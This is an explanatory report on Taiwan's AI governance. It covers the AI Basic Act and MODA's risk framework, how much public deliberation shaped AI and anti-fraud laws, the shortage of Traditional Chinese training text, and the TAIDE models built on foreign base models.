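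| Security and safety | Protection against threats and attacks | US Blueprint and Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI |
| Transparency and explainability | Suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output | EU ethics guidelines of 2019 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Avoiding biased algorithms as far as possible | US Blueprint |
| Accountability | Internal governance and responsibility to society | Singapore's proposed framework |

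The Act puts almost all of its duties on the government. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that it does not impose immediate operational obligations on private companies. It also has no fines. A company has to put warnings on a product only after the regulator for its sector, in consultation with MODA, has classified the product as high-risk. Article 11 also favours developers by requiring officials to give priority to new technologies and services where the rules on AI conflict with other laws, as long as they respect the seven principles.

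The regulators of each sector, such as finance or health, are to write the detailed rules. Article 16 requires MODA to produce a framework for classifying AI risks, which the regulators must follow. Article 18 gives the government until January 2028 to revise laws that do not fit the Act. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, approve of this "soft law" approach because it leaves room for innovation. They are less satisfied with the Act's treatment of digital rights, and find it unclear what part civil society will have in making policy or monitoring how the government carries it out.

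MODA published the first version of its risk framework on 7 July 2026, having aimed for the first quarter of the year. Under the framework, a regulator lists the ways its sector uses AI, checks each use against 20 types of risk, judges how serious the harm could be, and chooses a response. For example, a financial regulator might assess software that scores loan applicants. If the software could do serious harm by refusing people credit without any explanation or appeal, the regulator must classify it as high-risk, regardless of any safeguards already in place. The regulator considers those safeguards only at the last step, when it decides whether it needs new rules.

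In *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, Tseng describes the framework as a rulebook for government agencies. The framework also requires regulators to consider what society would lose by not using AI. Because of a resolution that legislators passed along with the Act, MODA has also published two assessments, one of AI's effects on human rights and one of its effects on children. Both leave specific measures to the regulators.

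### How the public could take part

The government officially took public comments on the draft through its Join platform for 60 days, until 13 September 2024. On the last day, the international digital rights group Access Now sent its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024). The group supported the draft's seven principles but wanted a ban on any system whose risks to human rights could not be sufficiently reduced. It also asked for public registers of AI systems, covering at least those that public authorities use.

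The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal organisation, was much more critical. It compared the draft to a train that could accelerate but had no brakes. Several of its objections correspond to later changes to the text.

| Objection to the 2024 draft | The Act as passed |
|---|---|
| It did not clearly name a lead authority | Article 2 names the NSTC |
| It set no deadline for reviewing existing laws | Article 18 allows two years |
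| It said only that regulators "may" follow MODA's risk framework | Article 16 says they "shall" follow it when they need rules for AI risks |
| It exempted research and development too broadly | Article 17 excludes real-world tests, and products or services, from the exemption |

These are closer matches than any between the Act and the assemblies. The foundation criticised particular clauses of a published draft, and those clauses later changed, but this does not prove that its comments caused the changes. The foundation had pointed out that other basic acts set deadlines of two or three years, so a careful drafter could have added one unprompted. The opposition parties' votes account for the choice of the NSTC. The Act also omits the foundation's larger demands for specific rights that people could claim and a list of banned uses such as social scoring.

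vTaiwan's part is harder to assess. Its volunteers listed the AI Basic Act and a guideline on generative AI among their topics for 2024, in a slide deck by Lin and colleagues, but the list gives no results for either. The cabinet had already issued guidelines in 2023 for its own agencies' use of generative AI, so a consultation in 2024 could have influenced only later ones.

The volunteers held a Polis discussion in late 2024 that drew 56 participants and 1,080 votes (vTaiwan, 2024). Participants considered whether the central government should make online deliberation a regular part of policymaking, not what the AI law should contain. In March 2025 the National Human Rights Commission, part of the Control Yuan, invited vTaiwan and other groups to discuss AI. The notes of that meeting, g0v's *3/31 監察院國家人權委員會分眾座談*, record a question about what the groups had done to influence the Act. vTaiwan's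 one-line answer was that it had held discussions using a method called "read the room". No known record connects those discussions to a clause in the Act.

### Where the assemblies' demands match the Act

Labelling looks like the closest match between the public's views and the Act. Nearly everyone who voted on the subject in the 2023 Polis survey wanted AI-generated content to label its sources, and the Act's principle of transparency calls for disclosure or labelling. The survey came a year before the draft, so it could have influenced it. But K&L Gates traces the principle to the EU's guidelines, which are four years older than the survey. The voters also wanted to know what sources the content came from, whereas a label that only identifies a picture as AI-generated satisfies the Act's wording. So far the Act doesn't require anyone to apply even that simpler label, and the risk framework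 lists disclosure of AI-generated content only as one of the measures a regulator may choose.

The Act's call for human oversight resembles the survey groups' view that final judgements should remain with humans. But it too more likely came from foreign models, because the idea was already in the OECD's recommendation.

Domestic politics explains the law's provision on culture better than the survey does. The survey's voters also wanted AI standards to take many cultures into account, and Article 13 requires the government to ensure that training data and AI output reflect the nation's diverse cultural values. The 2024 draft had a similar clause. But the NSTC had started TAIDE because of much the same concern in April 2023, several months before the survey. Officials were already aware of the issue, though the survey may have reassured them that people agreed.

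Article 7 requires the government to promote AI education in public agencies, schools and industry. That fits the survey's strong support for training civil servants before they use AI at work. But the fit doesn't show whether public deliberation led to the provision, since almost any government would adopt such a popular and inexpensive idea. The Act also doesn't require training before AI is used, which the survey statement called for.

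In the March 2024 poll, more than 80 per cent of respondents favoured large fines for platforms and the suspension of AI systems that break the standards. The Act has no fines, but it requires regulators to use their powers under other laws to restrict or ban uses of AI that violate the law by harming people, property or national security. The poll is not the only possible source of this requirement, because Access Now and the Judicial Reform Foundation had both asked for prohibitions, and the foundation pointed to the EU's AI Act as a model. The lack of fines fits the task force's decision in 2023 to put government before industry.

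Participants also wanted a continuing role. The first outcome MODA announced from the poll was that the government should invite the public to help form AI rules. One of the ten main concerns in MODA's longer report was whether citizens should join in policymaking instead of leaving it to experts and scholars. Article 6 of the Act creates a national AI strategy committee of officials, scholars, industry representatives and civil groups that work on AI. Article 5 requires consultation with interest groups, social organisations and experts on the tools for testing AI. Neither article provides for citizens chosen by lot, and the Act does not require the government to hold another assembly. The risk framework's summary directs members of the public with concerns to a section on how stakeholders can participate, but that section makes only a general commitment to cooperation.

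MODA's press release on the history of the Act, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, mentions expert meetings, consultations between ministries and public hearings. It doesn't mention the assemblies, although MODA organised them and had reason to claim credit. This is weak evidence by itself, because press releases can leave things out. But the Act's principles also have foreign sources, and there were bills before 2023, so the assemblies probably had little effect on the text.

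### The anti-fraud law of 2024

Tang's case is stronger for the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which the legislature passed in July 2024. According to a May editorial in the Taipei Times (2024), the cabinet's anti-fraud bills would require foreign platforms such as Facebook, Google and TikTok to register with the government, name a local legal representative, reveal who was paying for advertisements and take down scams. Platforms that broke the rules would face heavy fines. The draft also required advertisements to disclose when they used deepfakes or other AI-generated images of people.

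In Tang's account, more than 85 per cent of the poll's participants were happy with a bundle of policies and the other 15 per cent could live with it, "So, it became law." Tang has also described the process as taking two months "from broad listening to law". The dates allow for some influence but not for that speed:

- **23 March:** the poll takes place.
- **17 April:** MODA discusses the results with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
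- **May:** the cabinet sends its draft to the legislature.
- **July:** the legislature passes the law.

Two months is roughly the time from the poll to the draft. The law took about four.

The 85 per cent figure also means something different in MODA's results, where it is the share of participants who supported stronger self-regulation by platforms, which is nearly the opposite of a law with compulsory duties and fines. Almost the same share supported large fines, so the participants did not oppose such a law. But they rated each proposal separately and did not vote on a package, and those who gave a proposal the lowest score were not necessarily willing to live with it.

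MODA also did not present the poll as the origin of the law at the time. In its first announcement, it promised that the results would inform policies on AI development and said the next step would be a meeting about AI evaluation. The later report says the exercise would "correspond to" the cabinet's recently proposed anti-fraud draft, which implies that the two agreed but not that one produced the other. No known public record shows when officials began writing the clauses on platforms. They may have started before 23 March, since seven weeks or so is a short time to turn a poll into a cabinet bill.

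Much of the pressure also came from outside the poll. The Taipei Times editorial describes a 76-year-old man who joined a stock-tips group on the messaging app Line and was tricked into signing over a house worth NT$30 million. His daughter's Facebook post, which called Taiwan a "scammer's heaven", set off a wide public discussion. Tang recalls that all three parties in the legislature fast-tracked the bill. Politicians who had heard many such stories could have known that voters wanted action without hearing from the poll's 447 citizens.

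Some evidence does favour Tang. Tang connected the poll with paid advertising soon after it was held, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, so the link was not invented in later speeches. Tang also told the British consultants that officials had read the output of the discussions while drafting the law. The disclosure rule for deepfakes is the provision most likely to reflect the discussions, since participants had asked platforms to mark AI-generated images and video. Confirming that influence would require a draft from before the poll that lacked the rule.

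Whether the law has worked is a separate question from who thought of it. Tang says that advertisements in which scammers impersonate well-known people fell by more than 94 per cent within a year, and has called fraudulent advertising on Facebook and YouTube "a solved problem". Tang also mentions a fine of nearly NT$20 million for Facebook. The AI Basic Act contains no penalty of this kind. Fraud as a whole continued. In August 2025, Premier Cho Jung-tai told legislators that the public was unlikely to be satisfied with progress so far (Taipei Times, 2025). Fake investments were still among the five main types of scam, which together caused up to 90 per cent of losses. Both accounts can be true, because scammers who can no longer use one kind of advertisement can still reach people through private messages.

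### Could deliberation have set the agenda?

Defenders of the assemblies can reply that matching clauses are the wrong test, because citizens do not draft laws. An assembly can still be useful if it brings a problem to politicians' attention or shows them what the public will accept. Tang makes a similar argument, insisting that the poll did not bypass parliament. In Tang's account, the poll was a way to find out what people wanted, and legislators deliberated on the proposals themselves.

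The reply is reasonable, but it is more convincing for some kinds of influence than for others. The assemblies did not put AI legislation on the agenda, since the first bills came four years before them. Participants in the 2024 poll did not set its agenda either, since the organisers had already chosen the subject and written the proposals.

The poll could show that a policy had public support. A minister who wants to fine Facebook has a stronger case with evidence that about 85 per cent of a broad group of citizens approve, and MODA took the results into its meeting with the platforms within a month. This kind of influence would not show in the wording of a law. It is also hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary opinion survey, since support for fines was even higher before the participants deliberated. Liu's Participedia entry on the poll, revised in December 2024, records changes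 in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the poll's effect, with no mention of the law that had passed five months earlier.

Deliberation may have more opportunity to influence the rules that regulators still have to write under the AI Basic Act. Labelling, warnings and liability all depend on those rules. MODA's framework recommends that regulators talk at every step to the people affected, but it lets each regulator decide whom to invite.

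## The shortage of Traditional Chinese training text

The AI Basic Act requires the government to make training data reflect Taiwan's diverse cultures. This is hard because very little of the text that developers use comes from Taiwan.

Training text has a democratic origin if people wrote it in a democracy, where they could publish what they thought and others could contradict them. Most claims about Taiwanese text, such as that it is in Traditional characters, local or licensed, do not establish this. Text in Traditional characters may be a mainland news report converted by software. Local text may be a government gazette from 1970, written under the martial law that lasted until 1987. A licence shows only that the copyright owner agreed to the use. Even a collection of text with a democratic origin has no democratic input unless the public had some say in what went into it.

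### The withdrawal of CKIP-Llama-2-7b

On Friday 6 October 2023, the Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) Lab at Academia Sinica put CKIP-Llama-2-7b online, a test model adapted from Meta's Llama 2 for Traditional Chinese. The academy took it down the following Monday, the day before Taiwan's National Day.

*Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the model answered a test question about the date of National Day with 1 October. Users also reported that it gave the PRC's anthem as the national anthem and referred to the PRC's constitution when asked about the constitution. Global Voices reported that it named Xi Jinping when someone asked who "our country's leader" was. When another user asked who had created it, the model replied that Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed it and that its nationality was Chinese,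 according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), as quoted in the Chinese edition of Global Times.

Academia Sinica said the model was part of individual researchers' work to improve Llama 2's Traditional Chinese, not an official product. It could, for example, write analyses of people and events from the Ming and Qing dynasties. The reported budget was NT$300,000, or roughly US$9,000. Much of the training text was Taiwanese, including abstracts of academic theses, and some came from the Traditional Chinese Wikipedia. But the researchers also used the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist, a mainland collection of sample requests and answers.

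The researcher in charge said that questions about the anthem and National Day fell outside the model's intended use, and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations". That word usually refers to plausible inventions, and it describes this case poorly because the wrong answers about the state would all have been right for a user in Beijing.

Accounts differ on how the mainland text got into the model. *China data slowing Taiwan's AI efforts* (Ou and Chin, 2023) reports that Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, blamed Chinese web content that had reached the model through Llama 2. Global Voices instead blames two datasets that the team converted from Simplified characters for tuning. It describes both as mainland Chinese, although one, dolly-15K, came from the American company Databricks. The answer about Fudan University supports the tuning explanation, because a reply that specific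 probably came from sample answers written for, or by, a Chinese chatbot. No one is known to have compared the model with a version trained without the converted data, so Llama 2 may have contributed too.

Chinese state media took advantage of the episode, for example in Global Times' *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023). In Taiwan, the episode alarmed people across party lines. Sean Liao, a politician from the more Beijing-friendly KMT, warned that unnoticed Chinese data could be more dangerous than TikTok. Keanu Hsieh, an education entrepreneur, wanted the country to treat spending on collecting local text as defence spending. The case also led the Control Yuan to investigate how the state was supplying text for AI.

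### How scarce the text is

The developers of the leading models do not publish how much of their training text is in each script, so the available figures are estimates. In December 2024 the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) told the Control Yuan that Simplified Chinese made up no more than 2 per cent of OpenAI's training data, and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1 per cent. Lee told the investigators that Chinese made up about 2 per cent of OpenAI's and Meta's data and that Taiwan's share was 1 per cent of that, or 0.02 per cent of the whole. The investigation report gives no method for either estimate.

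Taken at face value, the estimates imply between 20 and 100 Simplified tokens for every Traditional one. Mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan, so Taiwan may not be producing unusually little text for its population. But a model's predictions depend on the total amount of text, not the amount per person.

Some of the existing text is hard to use. Lee told Ou and Chin that Taiwanese social media produce a lot of writing, but that much of it is gibberish, short-lived slang and quarrels on forums such as PTT and Dcard. Developers would have to clean it first, which is expensive. But leaving out the quarrels would remove some of the few written records of ordinary Taiwanese people arguing about politics.

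Eric Huang, who chaired the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, said researchers could either convert mainland text to Traditional characters or exclude everything from China. CKIP-Llama-2-7b shows the weakness of conversion. Huang warned that exclusion might leave a model with too little data, making it less versatile and more likely to make things up.

### Asking for permission

Training a model involves first copying the text. In June 2023 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office advised that developers need the owner's permission to copy protected works for training unless an exception such as fair use applies. The office also said that courts must decide each case. The TAIDE team therefore negotiated with owners one by one.

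The Control Yuan found that this had produced just 58 collections from the public sector. Only two were available in full on the government's open data platform: a finance ministry dictionary and information on tourist sites in Tainan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) had supplied about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, but the TAIDE team did not use them, and MODA did not know that. Most open government data consists of statistics and lists rather than the connected prose required to train a language model.

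Agencies often lack the right to give away the text on their own websites. An agency may have bought permission from a contractor to display an article but not to let others copy it. MODA suggested that developers start with websites where the agency had waived copyright altogether. It checked 186 agency websites and found only four with such a waiver, three of which belonged to MODA and its two agencies.

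The news agency CNA, which the Control Yuan treats as part of the public sector, asked the TAIDE team for a fee, while the private news site ETtoday offered its articles for free. In July 2025 CNA filed a criminal complaint against a doctoral student at National Taiwan University. The student had taken Traditional Chinese text, including 140,000 CNA articles, from an American open-source site and shared it for free. The two sides settled, and the student apologised and removed the whole collection, according to 數位時代's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026), an article republished from the magazine 今周刊.

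The case frightened other developers. Wu Che-yu, an artist, runs Taiwan.md, a website of articles about Taiwan meant mainly for AI companies to collect as training data. The site had 1,123 articles by October 2026. Wu told 今周刊 that the team drops a source if there is the slightest doubt about its copyright.

### MODA's sovereign corpus

To address these problems, MODA opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, a central collection with standard licences, on 24 December 2025. Under the strict definition of the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin, sovereign AI does not depend on a foreign country for its technology, training, operation or data, and the corpus supplies only the data.

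The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* reports the corpus's size at launch, and the Taipei Times gives its size a month later. The ministry released further figures in August. The latest figures come from a ministry statement in 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026), which reports that the corpus grew more than tenfold in nearly a year, to 6.5 billion tokens.

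| Date | Datasets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | over 2,000 | 0.6 billion |
| Late January 2026 | not given | 1.1 billion |
| Late August 2026 | about 5,000 | over 2 billion |
| Early December 2026 | over 8,000 | 6.5 billion |

The environment ministry provided about 3.5 billion of the corpus's 6.5 billion tokens, mostly research on subjects such as water quality and climate.

MODA's annual prizes may have encouraged contributors to favour quantity. The prize rules, *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026), rank contributors solely by the number of tokens they have uploaded by 31 October. A thousand pages on wastewater would therefore rank above a short collection of folk tales, even if developers had plenty of text on wastewater and no folk tales. The environment ministry won first prize among central agencies.

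The corpus is still tiny next to the training data of even a mid-sized model. Google trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, on 12 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 model* (2025). The corpus has 6.5 billion tokens, about 0.05 per cent of that.

That comparison understates what the corpus could add. If Traditional Chinese made up 0.1 per cent of Gemma's training text, the NSTC's upper limit for OpenAI, it would amount to 12 billion tokens, and the corpus would increase that by more than half. At Lee's 0.02 per cent, it would amount to only 2.4 billion tokens, and the corpus would be nearly three times as large. These figures are rough, partly because companies' software splits Chinese into tokens differently. Developers can also use the corpus for continued pretraining, in which it makes up a much bigger share of the text.

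By late August, 59 people and organisations had applied to use the corpus, among them the computer maker ASUS. At an event in December, MODA presented three users, including Twinkle AI, a community that trains small language models. The ministry's account of the event gives no test results comparing models trained with and without the corpus, so the benefit is still unmeasured.

### What official documents represent

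The Ministry of Digital Affairs asks for continuous prose in Traditional Chinese that people have written and checked and that reflects Taiwan's culture and viewpoint. It gave local governments ten categories of material to search, including policy papers, commissioned research, local histories, festival brochures and teaching materials.

Official documents are well suited to correcting the errors of CKIP-Llama-2-7b because they give the right National Day, president and constitution and use Taiwanese vocabulary. Agencies have usually checked them, and elected governments are responsible for most of the recent ones. Both main parties also run city governments that won prizes, with the KMT governing Taipei and Taichung and the Democratic Progressive Party governing Kaohsiung.

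But these documents mostly contain what governments tell the public. The categories include a mayor's reports to the city council but do not mention the councillors' replies. They also include officials' answers to residents' questions on city hotlines. A model trained mainly on such text would have many examples of how an agency explains a policy and few of how people complain about it. The corpus could therefore make a model more Taiwanese without exposing it to much of the disagreement that is part of Taiwan's democracy.

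Copyright law strengthens this bias by making official text and text older than Taiwan's democracy the easiest to obtain. Laws, official letters, officials' speeches and government press releases have no copyright in Taiwan, so agencies can release them immediately. Works by organisations lose protection 50 years after publication, so in 2026 the ones out of copyright are those published before 1976, during martial law or earlier.

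### Taigi, Hakka and Indigenous languages

Many Taiwanese people speak a language other than Mandarin. Taigi, also called Taiwanese, and Hakka are Chinese languages but differ greatly from Mandarin. The Indigenous languages are unrelated to Chinese, and their speakers write them in the Latin alphabet. A requirement for prose in Traditional Chinese therefore fits Mandarin best. It also fits Taigi and Hakka when people write them in characters, but it does not fit the Indigenous languages.

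The corpus contains some material in Taigi and Hakka. At launch, it included the education ministry's dictionaries of both languages. The public broadcaster's Taigi channel later added transcripts of its programmes and won a prize in the category for non-government contributors. Those transcripts are especially useful because they record everyday speech. In July 2026 MODA announced about 20 million tokens of Hakka material, now about 0.3 per cent of the corpus. This includes historical works and research reports as well as language resources, so some of it may be Mandarin text about Hakka people. MODA mentions nothing in an Indigenous language in its accounts of the launch and the first year.

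A sample application form on the corpus website shows how easily Mandarin can be used in place of Taiwan's other languages. MODA's fictional applicant wants to train a Taigi model but requests two Mandarin dictionaries. A real project that trained on those dictionaries would teach the model Mandarin.

### Licences and payment

Agencies can choose between two licences. The older open data licence allows any use, including commercial use, and agencies cannot revoke it. The new one, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) drew up with the Intellectual Property Office, covers only AI training. Under it, developers must credit each dataset, avoid output that closely resembles the original, and label what their models produce as AI-generated. MODA's access rules also let foreign companies and governments apply for access, so OpenAI could use a corpus that Taiwan built to reduce its own dependence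 on foreign AI. This is partly intentional, because MODA also wants foreign developers' models to reflect Taiwan.

The licences have attracted little private text. In October 2026 only 111 of the 7,161 datasets came from outside government. In September MODA had invited publishers and e-book platforms to contribute voluntarily and without payment, with a right to withdraw. A publisher that withdraws a book can stop new downloads but probably cannot affect a model already trained on it, because under the training licence the terms on the original text do not carry over to a finished model.

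Lee Po-feng, chair of the Open Culture Foundation, told 今周刊 that nobody would respond to a request for free text. The foundation had obtained material for a small training project only by negotiating with media companies and offering a one-off fee for two years' use. Lee also wants the authorities to state which kinds of training count as fair use. The lawyer Chen Chi-tung would go further and change the law, as Japan, Singapore and the EU have done, so that developers who obtain text lawfully do not risk prosecution. Chang Chung-hsin replies that the law already lets developers solve the problem by paying. Database companies have long negotiated with publishers, and Chang sees no reason for AI companies to get valuable writing free.

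An exception would bring in far more authors than payment would, including those too obscure for anyone to approach, but some would object. Payment respects authors' wishes but favours large publishers, who can negotiate. The two could be combined, and Chen also suggests collective licensing of the kind used for music, in which one body collects fees and shares them among the owners. On 16 October the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), the culture ministry and the Intellectual Property Office met content and AI companies to discuss payment. MODA said afterwards that it would encourage AI companies to pay for data, but it set no rates or start date.

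### Whether citizens had a say

Officials made almost all the decisions about the corpus. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) set the criteria, and at a meeting in March 2026 it asked each local government to list its texts, check the rights to them and schedule their release. The minutes record no role for residents. MODA also held 13 meetings and briefings with agencies and what it called stakeholders, but these were about getting text released.

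Members of the public can contribute their own writing, and the prize rules allow individuals to compete. Contributors control how their work is used, but they do not help decide what the corpus should contain. Participants in the 2023 workshops discussed open data and intellectual property, but this was two years before the corpus opened, and no known record connects the discussions to its criteria. Voters have some indirect influence through the governments they elect, as they do over any other official programme.

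The choice of training text would suit public deliberation better than many technical questions about AI. Participants would not need to know how training works to decide whether the government should next pay for transcripts of Indigenous-language broadcasts, buy rights to recent novels or digitise more environmental reports. MODA already publishes token counts, so people could check whether it had followed their priorities.

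## TAIDE and its dependence on foreign base models

TAIDE is the Taiwanese government's main attempt to turn local text into a usable language model. For every public version, the team has taken an open-weight model from an American company and trained it further on text from Taiwan, rather than pretraining its own model from scratch. The base models came from Meta at first and have come from Google since 2025.

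### How the team adapts a base model

The team enlarges the base model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can take in and produce. It adds 24,720 Chinese characters and common words, according to Li's *TAIDE*, a short description of the project.

A larger vocabulary makes the model faster in Traditional Chinese. The model produces one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through its weights. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, the software splits it into bytes, usually three for a Chinese character. A model whose vocabulary lacked both characters of 滑鼠, the Taiwanese word for a computer mouse, would need six tokens to write it, instead of one if the vocabulary included the whole word. Using fewer tokens also lets more text fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can process at once.

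One purpose of the continued pretraining that follows is to teach the model to use the new tokens. For a 2024 version, the team used about 140 gigabytes of Traditional Chinese text, or 43 billion tokens, according to a hosting company's summary, *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1* (2024). Li reports that the project used only licensed data. The text included laws, news, academic papers and the legislature's gazette, which records what both opposition members and ministers say.

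In the last stage, instruction tuning, the team trained the model on 128,000 sample conversations on subjects including translation, programming, general knowledge and "Taiwanese values". TAIDE's earlier models, which the team had adapted from Meta's Llama 2, generated the conversations. Any mistakes or political slant in those models' answers could therefore pass into the new model.

Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Li puts the training time for the 2024 version at 2,336 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip, or about four days on 24 of them. At the same speed, training a model of this size on 12 trillion tokens, the amount Google used for Gemma 3 12B, would take about 650,000 chip-hours, or 280 times as long.

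### Six models in two years

The table draws mainly on TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*. The number in each model's name, such as 7B, is its approximate number of weights in billions.

| Release | Model | Base model | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-7B | Llama 2 (Meta) | Commercial use allowed |
| April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-13B | Llama 2 (Meta) | For research only |
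| 29 April 2024 | Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Preview version |
| 11 February 2025 | Llama3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Context window up from about 8,000 tokens to 131,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | Gemma 3 (Google) | Better at office tasks and long conversations |
| 13 February 2026 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | Gemma 3 (Google) | Extra training on selected Taiwanese data |

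Foreign companies largely set TAIDE's schedule. Meta released Llama 3 four days after TAIDE's first public release, and Taiwanese users soon asked for a version of TAIDE based on it, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). The team trained and tested one within four days.

The next update took ten months. In Radio Taiwan International's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* (2025), Yao Chin-min, deputy head of the national computing centre, said that TAIDE could not follow every new version of Llama. The centre added that recent cuts to the National Science and Technology Council's budget would make the project less effective, because collecting data and developing models cost money. TAIDE's 2024 slides describe work on a 70-billion-weight version and on one based on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, but neither appears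 in the project's release timeline.

To download the Llama 2 version of TAIDE, users had to accept a TAIDE community licence and give their name, date of birth, country and affiliation, as a copy of the form in CHE-72's *TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat-Q2_K-GGUF* shows. The Llama 3 version has a separate licence, named in mchl914's *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-Q8_0-GGUF*.

The team's own test, taide-bench, covers five office tasks: writing articles, writing letters, summarising, translating English to Chinese, and translating Chinese to English. The Llama 3 version scored 8.620 on average, just below the 8.676 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. AI Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system set to benefit all sectors* describes using ChatGPT 4 to rate such answers, so an American model scored the Taiwanese model's writing. The test is reasonable evidence that TAIDE could draft a letter about as well as an older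 American model, but none of the tasks measures whether TAIDE reflects Taiwanese values.

### Downloads and classroom use

TAIDE had more than 170,000 downloads by February 2025, according to Radio Taiwan International. In mid-2026, its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed about 4,200 recent downloads across ten of its models. The Llama 3.1 version had about 1,290 of these, more than the newest model. Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use the models, since a whole school may share one copy and some copies may never be run.

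The best-documented use is at Rende Elementary School in Tainan, where pupils have practised Taigi and English with a TAIDE chatbot since September 2024 (Thian, 2026, *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door*). The team that built the chatbot, at the National University of Tainan, first tried a translation model from Meta, but it struggled with Taiwanese cultural expressions in the school's materials.

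The early difficulties had more to do with logins and teachers' worries than with language. Logging in took too long, so the team gave pupils scratch cards with a code. Some teachers feared that their lack of skill would disrupt lessons or that they would have more work. The team simplified the interface and visited the school, which paid teachers for part of the extra time. Thian gives no figures for how much the pupils learned.

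The chatbot also relies on a second American model, OpenAI's open-weight Whisper, which the team trained further. Whisper recognises the pupils' speech, and TAIDE translates it. The recordings stay on servers at the national computing centre rather than with a foreign company.

Other applications include a search tool for agricultural knowledge and a chat platform in Taigi and Hakka. In June 2026 the computing centre began offering computing power and workshops to companies and teams that want to build on TAIDE, CNA reported.

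### An office assistant or a defence against China

Official descriptions of TAIDE mostly concern its use for work. Premier Cho Jung-tai wanted it to make industry more productive and government more efficient, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system to expand applications* (2024). Li also describes it as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Yang's *NSTC releases new AI language model* reports that the council also wanted to counter the "information bias" of international models and take Taiwanese culture into account.

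The press has more often presented TAIDE as a defence against China. The American broadcaster NPR introduced Feng's *Why China, and now Taiwan, are making their own chatbots* (2024) by saying that Taiwan was developing chatbots "free of Chinese influence". The Decoder titled its article *Taiwan's "Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine" aims to counter China's grip*. A commentary in the Taipei Times warned that widespread use of Chinese AI products could change how Taiwanese people think, and called TAIDE an important start in defending digital sovereignty. Nikkei Asia still described local models in these terms in July 2026, according to TechNews's *日經亞洲* (2026).

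Calling TAIDE "free of Chinese influence" is an overstatement. Global Voices reports that the developers carefully filtered the data they added, but they could not filter the much larger body of text that Meta or Google had already used to train the base models.

The emphasis on China also leaves out the worries some of TAIDE's own developers had about relying on the United States. In an interview published by 台灣事實查核中心 as *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要*, Tsai Tzong-han, who led the project's model team, said that much local culture would disappear if everyone relied on GPT, which an American company trained. Tsai also feared that Taiwan would lose the ability to do its own research if it used foreign models for long, and pointed out that officials could not put confidential data into GPT. Running TAIDE on Taiwanese servers solves the confidentiality problem, but TAIDE is a much weaker answer to the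 other two worries because it is built on an American base model.

### What further training can change

The clearest evidence on continued pretraining in Taiwan comes from Taiwan-LLM, a university project that also started from Llama 2. Lin and Chen (2023) trained it on 35.1 billion tokens, nearly half of them from social media, and compared versions that had gone through different stages of training.

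| Version with 13 billion weights | Average on seven tests | Reading comprehension | Knowledge of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 | 34.1% | 46.0% | 59.2% |
| Taiwan-LLM without continued pretraining | 46.8% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| Taiwan-LLM | 54.0% | 87.6% | 70.9% |
| Taiwan-LLM with extra web text | 46.1% | 70.1% | 77.7% |

Instruction tuning produced most of the gain in reading comprehension but did not improve knowledge of Taiwan, which improved only when Lin and Chen added Taiwanese text. The finished model scored higher than GPT-4, which got 53.4 per cent, on the same questions about Taiwan. When asked where "NTU" is, for example, it answered National Taiwan University in Taipei, while ChatGPT answered Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

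Adding 9 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese web pages raised the score for knowledge of Taiwan again but lowered the overall average by almost eight points. Lin and Chen attribute the drop to the mixed quality of web text. Their result supports TAIDE's policy of selecting its sources, though permission to use a text does not guarantee its quality.

Continued pretraining can also teach a base model a language it handles less well. Hugging Face's *SARC-Taigi-LLM-27b (Taiwanese LLM)* reports results on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in Taigi. Further training raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 80.3 to 88.3 per cent, and that of Gemma 3 27B from 86.2 to 92.3 per cent. Without further training, the larger model scored nearly as high as the smaller one did with it, so an American company's release of a larger model can improve performance in Taigi nearly as much as a Taiwanese team's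 training of a smaller one.

None of these tests measured political views, which are harder to change reliably. Thousands of Taiwanese passages that give "our national day" as 10 October would probably teach a model to give that date in Traditional characters. They would do much less to change its answer in Simplified characters because, as Ko found, a model can learn to answer differently in each script.

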